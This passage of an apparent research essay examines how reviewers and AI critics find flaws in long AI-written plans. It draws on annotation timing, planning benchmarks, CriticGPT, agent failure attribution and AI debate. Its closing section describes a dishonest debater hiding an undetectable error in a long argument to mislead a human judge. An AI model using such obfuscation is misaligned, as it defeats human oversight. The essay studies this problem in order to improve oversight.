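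Reviewers in this study marked clauses faster once they knew the story. They took a median of 41 seconds a clause overall but 116 seconds for each of the first five, which added about six minutes at the start. Highlighting the relevant sentences of the story in advance cut the time for the first five clauses to 60 seconds each, but made almost no difference to the overall median. Most reviewers said they had to read the whole source document anyway.

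Checking difficult reasoning is much slower. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees, to label every step of 200 AI-written solutions to recent olympiad problems. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 minutes to review, and the longest took four hours. The 1,860 step labels took over 500 hours in total, or about 16 minutes each. Annotators could consult official solutions, which reviewers of a new plan would not have.

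Even with that much care, some labels point to the wrong place. The instructions required annotators to mark a proof's last step as wrong if the proof overlooked an entire case, because the missing case had no step of its own. Under the same rule, a reviewer of the hospital plan would record a missing comparison of records as a fault in step 10, the shutdown of the old database.

### Bits per hour

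These times and error rates allow a rough estimate of how much information an hour of review can supply. Suppose a reviewer has to pick one of n equally likely options, is right with probability p, and otherwise picks one of the wrong options at random. The information in the answer is

$$I = \log_2 n - H_b(p) - (1-p)\log_2(n-1)$$

where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the reviewer is right. For a preference between two answers, n is 2. A reviewer who is always right supplies 1 bit, and one who is right 80% of the time supplies only 0.28. At 419 seconds a comparison, these are 8.6 and 2.4 bits an hour.

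A reviewer who marks the one faulty sentence among 20 supplies up to log₂ 20, or 4.3, bits. The next table assumes that the reviewer compares two answers, picks the better one 80% of the time, and marks one sentence in each. One column uses CH-Wang and colleagues' figure of 455 seconds per pair. The other assumes that marking adds 50% to that time, as Song and colleagues' estimate suggests.

| Chance of naming the right sentence | Bits per named sentence | Bits an hour, marking adds 9% | Bits an hour, marking adds 50% |
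|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.32 | 71 | 51 |
| 80% | 2.75 | 46 | 33 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 21 | 15 |
| 30% | 0.47 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Comparison alone gives 2.4 bits an hour. Marking yields more than that unless the reviewer names the right sentence only about one time in ten, in which case the result depends on how much extra time marking takes. The agreement figures can't show which row applies in practice, because real answers have several faults and two reviewers who name different ones may both be right.

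Whole-output judgments can yield more information per hour when reviewers rank several outputs instead of comparing two. Wu and colleagues' workers ranked four answers in six minutes. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, so each ranking carries up to 4.6 bits, or up to 46 bits an hour. Their answers were much shorter than CH-Wang and colleagues', which explains part of the difference from 8.6 bits an hour.

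A label that carries 4 bits can remove at most 4 bits of a learner's uncertainty, and it may remove far less of the uncertainty that matters. A mark on a clumsy phrase in step 7 of the hospital plan carries as many bits as a mark on the backup command, although only the backup command endangers the bookings. A single bit from a failed rollback rehearsal could be more useful than either. A model also learns little new from a tenth plan marked for the same bad command.

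The training method can waste information too, for instance by adding up all the marks on a plan into one reward.

### A 50-page plan

Marking added only 9% to annotation time in CH-Wang and colleagues' study because the annotators had to read both answers closely anyway. Whether this holds for a 50-page plan is uncertain, since none of the studies above timed both marking and a single verdict on a document of that length.

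Marking faults need not take relatively more time in a longer plan. If a plan is ten times as long and has ten times as many faults, reading and marking both take ten times as long, and the extra share stays at 9%. This assumes that the reviewer reads the whole plan either way, but a verdict doesn't always require that. A 50-page plan with 500 words a page takes 100 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw on page 10 can reject the plan after 20 minutes but has to read for another 80 to mark the remaining faults, so marking takes at least five times as long as the verdict. PRM800K's labellers avoided this extra reading by stopping at the first wrong step, but doing so in a plan would leave the later faults unmarked.

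For a plan that passes, though, writing down a verdict for each step would add very little time to a careful judgment of the whole. Pandit and colleagues count a solution as correct only if every step is correct, so a reviewer has to check all of it before approving it. Their first round of grading took nearly ten minutes a step, and at that rate a 50-step plan would take about eight hours. A reviewer who skims the plan and gives it 8 out of 10 needs much less time, but is likely to miss a wrong backup command.

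Each mark could also take longer to make in a longer plan. A reviewer can highlight a bad command in seconds, but checking a rollback promise on page 40 may require searching the earlier pages for how long the plan keeps its logs. Tiredness could also matter, but a seven-minute test can't detect it.

Marking faults might yield more bits per hour than comparing whole plans, even if it takes much longer. Reading two 50-page plans at the speed above takes 200 minutes, so a comparison yields at most 0.3 bits an hour. Naming one faulty page in each plan adds at most 11.3 bits. The maximum rises to 3.4 bits an hour if marking adds 9% to the time, and to 1.8 if it doubles the time. Both figures assume that the fault in each plan lies on a single page.

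## What is missed when parts are reviewed separately

A review in parts can miss the hospital's log conflict because reviewers don't see both steps or because they have nowhere to report the conflict. If the hospital sends step 2 to a storage engineer and step 9 to a support manager, neither sees the step that would reveal the problem, so both need to see more of the plan. A single reviewer who reads all ten steps may notice the conflict, but needs a better form to record it if the current one offers only "right" or "wrong" for each step. Experiments that compare reviews of parts with reviews of the whole have mostly studied the first problem, using people or programs that could not see the other parts.

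### Translations judged by the sentence and by the article

In 2018, researchers at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences from 0 to 100, and the scores for the human and machine translations did not differ significantly. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested whether this result came from judging sentences in isolation.

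They showed the same human and machine translations to professional translators, who averaged nearly 14 years of experience, and asked which version was better. The translators compared single sentences in random order and also whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. Four judged adequacy, meaning how well the English expressed the Chinese original, and another four saw only the English and judged its fluency. No rater was supposed to see the same text both as single sentences and as part of a whole article. Some texts overlapped by accident, so the researchers excluded the affected raters' single-sentence judgments. A few items contained a translation with shuffled words to catch careless raters.

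| Question | What raters saw | Human better | Tie | Machine better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 41.4% | 9.1% | 49.5% |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 52.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 51.0% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 49.5% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

When the raters judged adequacy one sentence at a time, they had no significant preference between the human and machine translations (p = 0.24), but they significantly preferred the human translation when they judged whole articles. On fluency, they preferred the human translation in both cases, and seeing the whole article mainly changed preferences for the machine translation into ties.

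The follow-up paper *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reports the same ratings and adds examples and error counts. In an article about a festival in Hong Kong, the machine translation had "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only the second sentence, especially without the Chinese, has little reason to object to "Python". In another article, the machine translation used three different names for a phone app within six sentences. The human translators used one name throughout in both articles.

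To count such errors, a bilingual member of the team examined 150 sentences in context without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated them. Of the machine's sentences, 118 contained an error, but only 12 contained one that was visible only in context and fitted no other category. Some of the 30 sentences with a wrong name probably also needed context to detect, but even if all of them did, the total would be at most 42 of the 118. Most errors were therefore local, but when two translations are close in quality, a few inconsistencies can determine which one readers prefer.

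The effect of showing raters more text depends on what that text reveals. Läubli and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second human translation, which editors had polished for fluency. This translation left out part of the meaning in 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 22 in the original human translation. On adequacy, raters preferred the machine translation for 34.6% of single sentences and 41.0% of whole articles, so seeing more text did not reduce their preference for it in this comparison.

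The raters also agreed only modestly with one another (Cohen's kappa between 0.13 and 0.32). The machine translated each sentence separately, which made inconsistent names likely. A language model that writes a plan can see its earlier steps, so it should make fewer such mistakes. Still, the experiment is good evidence that competent reviewers can miss flaws when they see only a part. It does not compare forms of review, because raters of whole articles also gave just one preference, which does not identify the festival's name as the problem.

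### True statements in a false order

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built texts in which every statement is true but the story is false. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she breaks up with him, and later she goes out with John. A version that puts her going out with John before the violence suggests that Amy provoked it.

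They made these texts from correct summaries of books and television episodes:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, split the summary into events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the events by a chosen amount.
3. The model wrote a new text by adding one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the ones already in the text.

The amount of shuffling for n events is

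$$D = \frac{\text{number of pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The MontageLie benchmark has four false versions of each of 1,303 summaries. The versions differ in D, the share of event pairs whose order is swapped. In the easiest to detect, D is between 0.8 and 0.9, which nearly reverses the story. In the hardest, D is between 0.05 and 0.15, which is three to six of the 45 pairs in a story of ten events. The benchmark also includes paraphrases that use devices such as flashbacks, so an unusual order of telling doesn't by itself mean a story is false. When people checked 200 of the false texts, they found that nearly all kept the original events and changed the meaning.

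The table shows how well automatic checkers told true summaries from false ones when given the full source. The score is the chance that a checker rates a random true summary above a random false one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Checker | What it judges | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Each fact separately | 50.5 |
| SummaC (better of two versions) | Each sentence separately | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.6 |
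| GPT-4o-mini | The whole summary | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | Each fact, and the order of events | 65.3 |

FactScore also ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the gap of nearly 14 points between the first and fourth rows comes from the checking method. FactScore's failure is expected because every fact it checked was true. The whole-summary score is also low, so a checker can miss the flaw even when given the entire text.

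Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which keeps the separate checks and adds one for order. It divides the facts into events and descriptions, checks each against the source, and then sorts the correct events twice, once as the source has them and once as the summary does. The score is

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

where S_E is the share of events that are true, S_D is the share of descriptions that are true, α is the proportion of facts that are events, and S_EO is 1 minus the D between the two orders. Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all true, but half of the event pairs are in the wrong order. Its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, while checking only the facts would give it 1.

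DoveScore can record relations between parts, which FactScore cannot. But its sorting step also gives the model all the events together, so either change could explain the improvement over FactScore. DoveScore scored only one point higher than GPT-4o-mini's judgment of the whole summary, and slightly lower on the hardest texts.

It also records only one kind of relation. A similar check on the hospital plan could detect whether the comparison of records in step 6 came after the clinics had switched. But it would miss the log conflict, because steps 2 and 9 are already in a sensible order. Every false text in MontageLie was designed to have a flaw between its parts, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are.

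### Summaries of summaries

Reviewing in parts is appealing because it saves so much time. In OpenAI's 2021 study *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks into which OpenAI divided the work. The model summarized about 200 passages per book, then summarized groups of those summaries, and usually reached a summary of the whole book after three such rounds.

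Reviewers judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of the model's own earlier summaries, so reviewers had to treat any mistakes in them as true. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A reviewer who saw only the passage could easily accept this, and reviewers at the next level would then take the marriage proposal as fact.

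For the final test, OpenAI chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one in full and rate summaries of the whole book from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5. The average was far below that of human summaries. Ratings for whole books were significantly lower than for any of the smaller tasks, and OpenAI attributed this to errors that accumulate from level to level.

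The summaries often read more like lists of events than coherent accounts, although the instructions were to cover larger themes. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The paper also describes how a theme can be lost without a clear mistake at any level. If a novel builds up resentment between two characters through many small details, each chapter summary can reasonably leave out its details as too minor, and the book summary then misses one of the main themes.

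This test did not isolate the effect of reviewing in parts, because the model also wrote in parts. The model, GPT-3, had earlier summaries as context but could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Summarizing a book is also harder than summarizing a passage, so ratings would probably drop somewhat under any kind of review.

Feedback on the larger units didn't solve the problem either. Training on only the first group of passages and their combined summary worked about as well as training on every level, and the last large model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers could not explain this, but one possible reason is that reviewers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

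The paper suggests letting reviewers of higher-level summaries consult the original text when something looks confusing or contradictory. For a long plan, this would mean giving the reviewer of one section access to all the others.

In each of these studies, a person or system worked without access to the other parts. None tested reviewers who read everything but can only record a separate verdict on each part. To test that, researchers could give two groups the same complete plan and let only one group link steps, for example by writing "steps 2 and 9 conflict". If both groups noticed the conflict equally often but only one could record it, the feedback format would be causing the omission. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence against reviewing parts separately mainly shows the problems with reading only some of them.

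### Plans that pass most checks and still fail

Several benchmarks score a plan's parts and the whole plan separately. TravelPlanner, an early one from 2024, asked for multi-day trips under many constraints. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent based on GPT-4-Turbo produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time. Later models do much better, but the two kinds of score still differ widely.

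*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on trips scheduled to the minute and on shopping lists with budgets and coupons. Half of a trip's partial score is the share of eight practical dimensions the plan gets right, such as opening hours, travel times and costs. The other half depends on whether the plan meets all of the user's personal requests. A trip counts as correct only if it gets all eight dimensions right and meets every request. For shopping, the partial score is the share of the right products in the basket.

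*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses trips whose bookings depend closely on one another and counts how many timing constraints each plan satisfies. The table combines its results with those on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard from March 2026. More capable models have appeared since then.

| Task | Planner | Partial score (%) | Whole plan correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPlanning, travel | GPT-5.2 | 85.8 | 35.0 |
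| DeepPlanning, travel | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.2 | 61.5 |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 61.4 |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.3 | 56.2 |
| WorldTravel, timing only | GPT-5.2 | 78.1 | 32.7 |
| WorldTravel, timing only | People (30 tasks) | 93.5 | 77.9 |

A plan with many requirements has many chances to fail, so unrelated local mistakes produce a gap between scores on individual requirements and the share of plans that are fully correct. On the travel tasks, GPT-5.2 passed the eight practical dimensions 88.5% of the time on average and met the personal requests 83.3% of the time. If these failures were independent and the eight dimensions equally hard, 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or 31%, of its plans would be fully correct. The actual figure was 35%, so the gap by itself is no evidence of flaws in how the parts fit together, though Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that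 models struggle to combine correct actions into a coherent plan.

The same is true of simpler instructions. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models up to three constraints on an answer, such as including certain keywords a set number of times. For most models, the pass rate with three constraints was about a third of the pass rate with one. At that ratio, a model that passed 41% of tasks with one constraint would pass about 14% with three. If failures were independent, it would pass about 7% (0.41³).

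For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation on the travel tasks predicts that 24% of plans would be correct, but 61.5% were. Claude failed slightly more of the eight dimensions per plan than GPT-5.2 did (1.11 compared with 0.92), but its failures were concentrated in fewer plans, so it produced far more usable trips. A reward based on the average partial score would favour GPT-5.2's plans, while a reward for complete success would favour Claude's.

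One decision can break several constraints, so failures can cluster. As *WorldTravel* explains, booking a museum for 10:30 pushes lunch past noon and leaves less time for the afternoon. GPT-5.2's infeasible trips broke about a third of their timing constraints on average. A reviewer who marked every broken constraint would penalize lunch and the afternoon visit as well as the booking that caused the problem.

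It is more informative to look at which checks fail. One WorldTravel constraint relates two consecutive activities, i and j:

$$s_j \geq f_i + \tau_{ij} + \delta_j$$

In a travel plan, an activity can start only after the previous one has finished and the traveller has had time for the journey and for an arrival buffer, such as a security queue. If a museum visit ends at 12:00, the restaurant is 20 minutes away and the buffer is 10 minutes, a table at 12:15 is too early. A reviewer who checks each booking separately will miss this conflict.

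On average, the ten models tested satisfied this constraint 40% of the time, compared with 42% for minimum visit length and 27% for entry slots and opening hours. Constraints on single activities therefore failed about as often as this one, or more often. However, the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, because a model may make a visit too short only to make room for the next booking.

TREK, published in July 2026, tested the most recent model of any of these benchmarks. A program checks each trip plan on nine dimensions, and people confirmed that every feasible task has a solution that passes them all. GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the 533 feasible tasks. Its main weakness was meeting needs the user had only implied, for instance by mentioning that children or a disabled traveller were coming. It fully met such needs in 46.3% of the tasks that had them, and passed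 each of the other dimensions at least 86.7% of the time.

Most of these failures are fairly local, because a hotel or attraction lacks a facility the traveller needs. A reviewer who knows the traveller's needs could mark the booking without reading the rest of the trip. By contrast, 13.3% of GPT-5.6's plans left too little time to travel between places, and these were at most a quarter of its faulty plans. The weakest of the 15 models made this error in 93.8% of its plans. If this pattern holds elsewhere, flaws between steps become rarer as models improve but do not disappear.

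Zhang and colleagues found a higher share of whole-plan failures in 140 failed runs of Claude Opus 4.5. They counted 153 failures to make the whole plan work and 107 violations of unstated local constraints, such as booking four people on a flight with two free seats. A run could contain several failures. The whole-plan category is broad, though, and includes missed discounts and repetitive restaurant choices as well as overlapping activities. They also designed the tasks to require coordination across the whole plan, so ordinary plans may have fewer of these failures.

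None of these benchmarks measures what reviewers miss, because programs check the finished plan, using a test the designers wrote for each relation that matters. The results do show how often plans contain errors that someone reviewing the parts separately could miss, at least when the relations concern time and money. Nobody has written a comparable list of tests for the ways a hospital migration can go wrong.

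### Software failures that need several conditions at once

Software engineering offers a base rate from outside AI. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) used failure reports to work out how many conditions, such as particular settings or input values, had to occur together for each failure.

| Software | Failures that needed at least two conditions | Failures that needed at least three |
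|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 34% | 3% |
| NASA database | 32% | 7% |
| Web server | 58% | 30% |
| Web browser | 71% | 24% |

No failure in these four sets needed more than six conditions to occur. Depending on the set, between a third and nearly three-quarters of failures needed at least two, so tests that vary one condition at a time could miss many of them.

The study counted the conditions that trigger a failure, not the places where the fault is, so it doesn't show that a third or more of the flaws in plans lie between steps. Suppose a hospital program has a report that divides the number of patients by the number of beds in each ward. The program crashes only if someone requests the report and a ward has no beds. The failure needs two conditions, but the fault is in one line, where a reviewer could mark it.

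The figures are more useful for designing tests of a whole plan. The hospital could rehearse a rollback on day 1 and, separately, run the new database for 20 days without a rollback. Both rehearsals would succeed, but a rollback on day 20 would fail.

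## Whether reviewers and AI critics can locate a flaw spread across a plan

A reviewer who reads all ten steps of the hospital plan has the information to find the log conflict, but can still miss it, or can feel sure that a late rollback would go wrong without knowing why. AI critics can read far more text than people can, and developers increasingly use them to point out faults. Their record on code and long agent runs gives some idea of how often a reviewer with the full text can locate a flaw.

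### A critic trained on inserted bugs

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code written by ChatGPT. It quotes a passage, comments on what is wrong with it, and moves on to the next problem. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it as follows:

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if a code review had found it.
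2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code.
4. A reward model learns from the rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic against it.

The contractors had inserted the bug themselves, so they could easily tell which critiques caught it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

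In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, a second person preferred their critiques to those of unassisted reviewers more than 60% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but reviewers deleted some of these reports, so the teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. Reviewers added their own comments less often than they deleted CriticGPT's, which suggests that they usually didn't catch the flaws it missed.

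OpenAI acknowledged that the answers were short and that the work covered only errors a reviewer can point out in one place. The training method could probably also handle errors spread across a plan. For example, a contractor could take a sound hospital plan that keeps its logs for 30 days, change the period in step 2 to 7 days, and reward critiques that name both step 2 and the step it now conflicts with. The main doubt is whether a critic trained on planted conflicts would find the ones that models produce themselves, since McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs differed considerably from natural ones.

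### Reviewing a change with the rest of the code in view

Most automated code reviewers used to see only the lines that a programmer had changed, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. Such a reviewer is like someone who receives step 2 of the hospital plan without step 9. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 access to all of a project's code and let it run programs. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the change. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

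This is good evidence that a wider view helps an AI critic find problems in how parts interact. But the test added repository access and the ability to run code together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A critic of the hospital plan could read the whole plan but couldn't try it out unless someone set up a rehearsal.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. When OpenAI's coding agent had written the entire change, the reviewer commented 36% of the time, and 46% of those comments led to a correction. These figures show that many comments were useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

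It misses some bugs by design, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want it to report the findings with the highest expected value:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a real bug wastes 60 minutes if nobody reports it, and a false alarm wastes 10 minutes on top of the time spent checking it. If checking takes 5 minutes, a comment is worth making when it is at least 21% likely to be right. If checking takes 30 minutes because the programmer has to trace the problem through several files, the threshold rises to 57%. A reviewer tuned this way will leave more suspected flaws unreported when they are spread out, unless such flaws also waste more time when missed. OpenAI uses more sensitive checks in training, where a false alarm doesn't waste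 a programmer's time. Reusing a deployed reviewer's comments as training labels could produce too few labels on interaction flaws.

### Finding the step where a long run went wrong

Researchers have also given models the complete record of a failed agent run and asked which step caused the failure. Such a record resembles a long plan because an early decision can cause trouble much later. Unlike an unexecuted plan, it also contains error messages and test results.

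*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures by teams of AI agents. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, identifying the agent and the step at fault, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best methods based on GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 148 annotated runs, and the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

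On the longer Who&When runs, GPT-4o named the agent at fault about 54% of the time when it read the whole run at once, compared with 34% when it went through the run step by step and stopped at the first apparent mistake. Reading everything at once was worse for finding the exact step (4.4% compared with 7.9%), but better when any answer within five steps of the right one counted (43% compared with 34%). A critic that sees the whole text may therefore be able to locate a flaw approximately but not exactly.

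Scores have risen since then, but locating the exact error remains hard. *FALAT* (2026), a method that traces how decisions and messages depend on one another, reached 46.0% on the shorter Who&When runs and 29.1% on the longer ones. The best GPT-4o results had been 25.5% and 8.8%. Two larger benchmarks use longer runs and newer models. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRAVERSE, which covers software engineering, computer use and science. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps.

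| Benchmark | What counts as the true step | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success | 46.0% on short runs, 29.1% on long runs (FALAT) |
| TRAVERSE | The earliest step that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any solution | 26.8% in software, 32.3% in computer use (best of six leading models) |
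| LongRCA Bench | The earliest step that introduced a decisive error nobody later repaired | 17.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol reading the whole log, 30.0% with a specialized search method |

The LongRCA figures come from a sample of 200 runs. LongRCA's search method summarizes the log in segments to find suspicious steps, then compares each step with the instructions the agent had received to see whether they already contained the error.

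Larger models aren't reliably better at locating mistakes, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found on Who&When. Training on labelled mistakes seems to matter more. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, which located the first mistake in a run better than the six leading models. This training also made Scout useful for judging whole runs. When they used it to choose the best of several runs by the same agent, success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

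People find the task hard too. When two LongRCA annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. TRAVERSE annotators agreed much more closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, but their runs typically had about 30 steps. Some of the model answers that such benchmarks count as errors are probably defensible.

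Benchmark builders can avoid disputed labels by inserting the errors themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro starts from successful runs, inserts one error into each, and keeps the runs that then fail, so the step that caused the failure is known. But inserted errors may be too easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined another benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural errors. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, because it did better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. If an error can be found by reading one turn, finding it doesn't test whether a critic can connect distant steps. A critic may also be able to guess the labelled step from where such steps usually fall, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports how far a method beats a guess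 based on position.

### Whether there is a decisive step

All three definitions in the table select a single step, but they can select different steps for the hospital's log conflict. Correcting either step 2 or step 9 would save the plan. Under the Who&When rule, annotators label step 2 because it comes first, provided that they regard the 7-day deletion as a mistake. Under the TRAVERSE rule, they judge each step by the information the agent had at the time. Deleting the logs after 7 days was reasonable when the agent wrote step 2, so they label step 9. Training on the first label teaches a model to keep logs longer, while the second teaches it to promise shorter rollback periods.

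*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) argues that looking for a single step misses failures that several steps contribute to, so it labels a set of steps instead. This is an improvement, but it counts only steps that were wrong given what came before, which would still leave out step 2. Even a set that included steps 2, 4 and 9 would not show that two of them are parts of one fault and the third is a separate fault.

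Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced the annotator's judgment with a measurement. They applied repeated continuation, the method behind Math-Shepherd's step labels, to a software agent's failed runs. If V(h_t) is the chance of success after step t, the share of the failure that belongs to step t is

$$\rho_t = \frac{V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)}{V(h_0)}$$

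In a failed run, these shares add up to 1, so responsibility can be split among several steps. As with other step labels based on future success, the split depends on how the model tends to act. Suppose the model planning the hospital's move chooses 7-day deletion half of the time and 30-day storage otherwise, later promises a rollback of either 30 or 7 days, and makes no other mistakes.

| How often the model promises 30 days | Chance of success before step 2 | After choosing 7-day deletion | After promising 30 days | Share of step 2 | Share of step 9 |
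|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 11% | 89% |

The plan's wording is the same in both rows. The shares show where this particular model tends to go wrong, which is useful for training it, but they do not establish which step is at fault.

Shen and colleagues examined 47 failed runs and found that a single step accounted for at least half of the decline in the agent's chance of success in only 17. In the other 30, the decline was spread over many steps. They then asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to find the first mistake in each run. Of 188 answers, 7 named the step with the largest drop. The agent's chance of success did not fall at all at 66% of the steps the models marked. The largest drop often came early, when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis while reading files, but the models tended to mark the later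 point where it stated or acted on that diagnosis.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a step can be the first mistake without being the most damaging one. The measurement is also imprecise. In simulated repetitions, it identified the same step only 28% of the time, even with nearly 300 restarts per run. But if hundreds of restarts cannot reliably single out one step, we can hardly expect a reviewer to do so after reading the run once.

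*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that benchmarks with one correct answer make models look worse at finding faulty steps than they are. Three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by only one. The researchers then sampled several answers from each AI model, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random answers score 0.13. A ranking like this could serve as a training signal, with stronger penalties for steps that more reviewers mark. But it would still treat each step separately, and a conflict between steps that only one expert noticed would rank near the bottom.

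### Arguments that are wrong somewhere

In these studies, a careful reader might at least have found the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a harder case. It reports tests of debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides. The hope was that the honest side could always point to the weak step in a false argument, so the judge would need to check only that step. But in trials with human debaters, the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem.

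Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test proves has prime factors, though nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger than X, and so has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which one could use the same skill to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, but they found they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

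A debater can support a false answer with a claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and repeats this for many rounds. By the end, some of the claims are almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which.

Consider an argument with 100 steps, exactly one of them wrong, and no clue about which. Each step is 99% likely to be right, yet the argument as a whole is certainly wrong. A judge who doesn't know that there is an error, and starts out thinking that a flawed argument and a sound one are equally likely, learns slowly from checking steps at random:

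| Steps checked, all found to be right | Chance that checking this many would have exposed the error | Remaining probability that the argument is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 47% |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 90 | 90% | 9% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

If the error is a conflict between two steps in a 100-step plan, a reviewer has 4,950 pairs to check. At 30 seconds a pair, the reviewer would need more than 20 hours to have an even chance of finding it.

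Step labels work badly when a reviewer knows that one step of a 100-step argument is wrong but can't tell which. A reviewer who gives each step its most likely verdict will mark all 100 as right. Ninety-nine of those labels are correct, but the worthless argument gets a perfect score. A reviewer who has to mark one step as wrong will choose a sound one 99 times out of 100. Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If each of the 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the argument is right 37% of the time, while an argument with exactly one wrong step is never right. Every step scores 0.99 in both cases, so only a verdict on the whole argument can distinguish them.

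### Attempts to solve the problem

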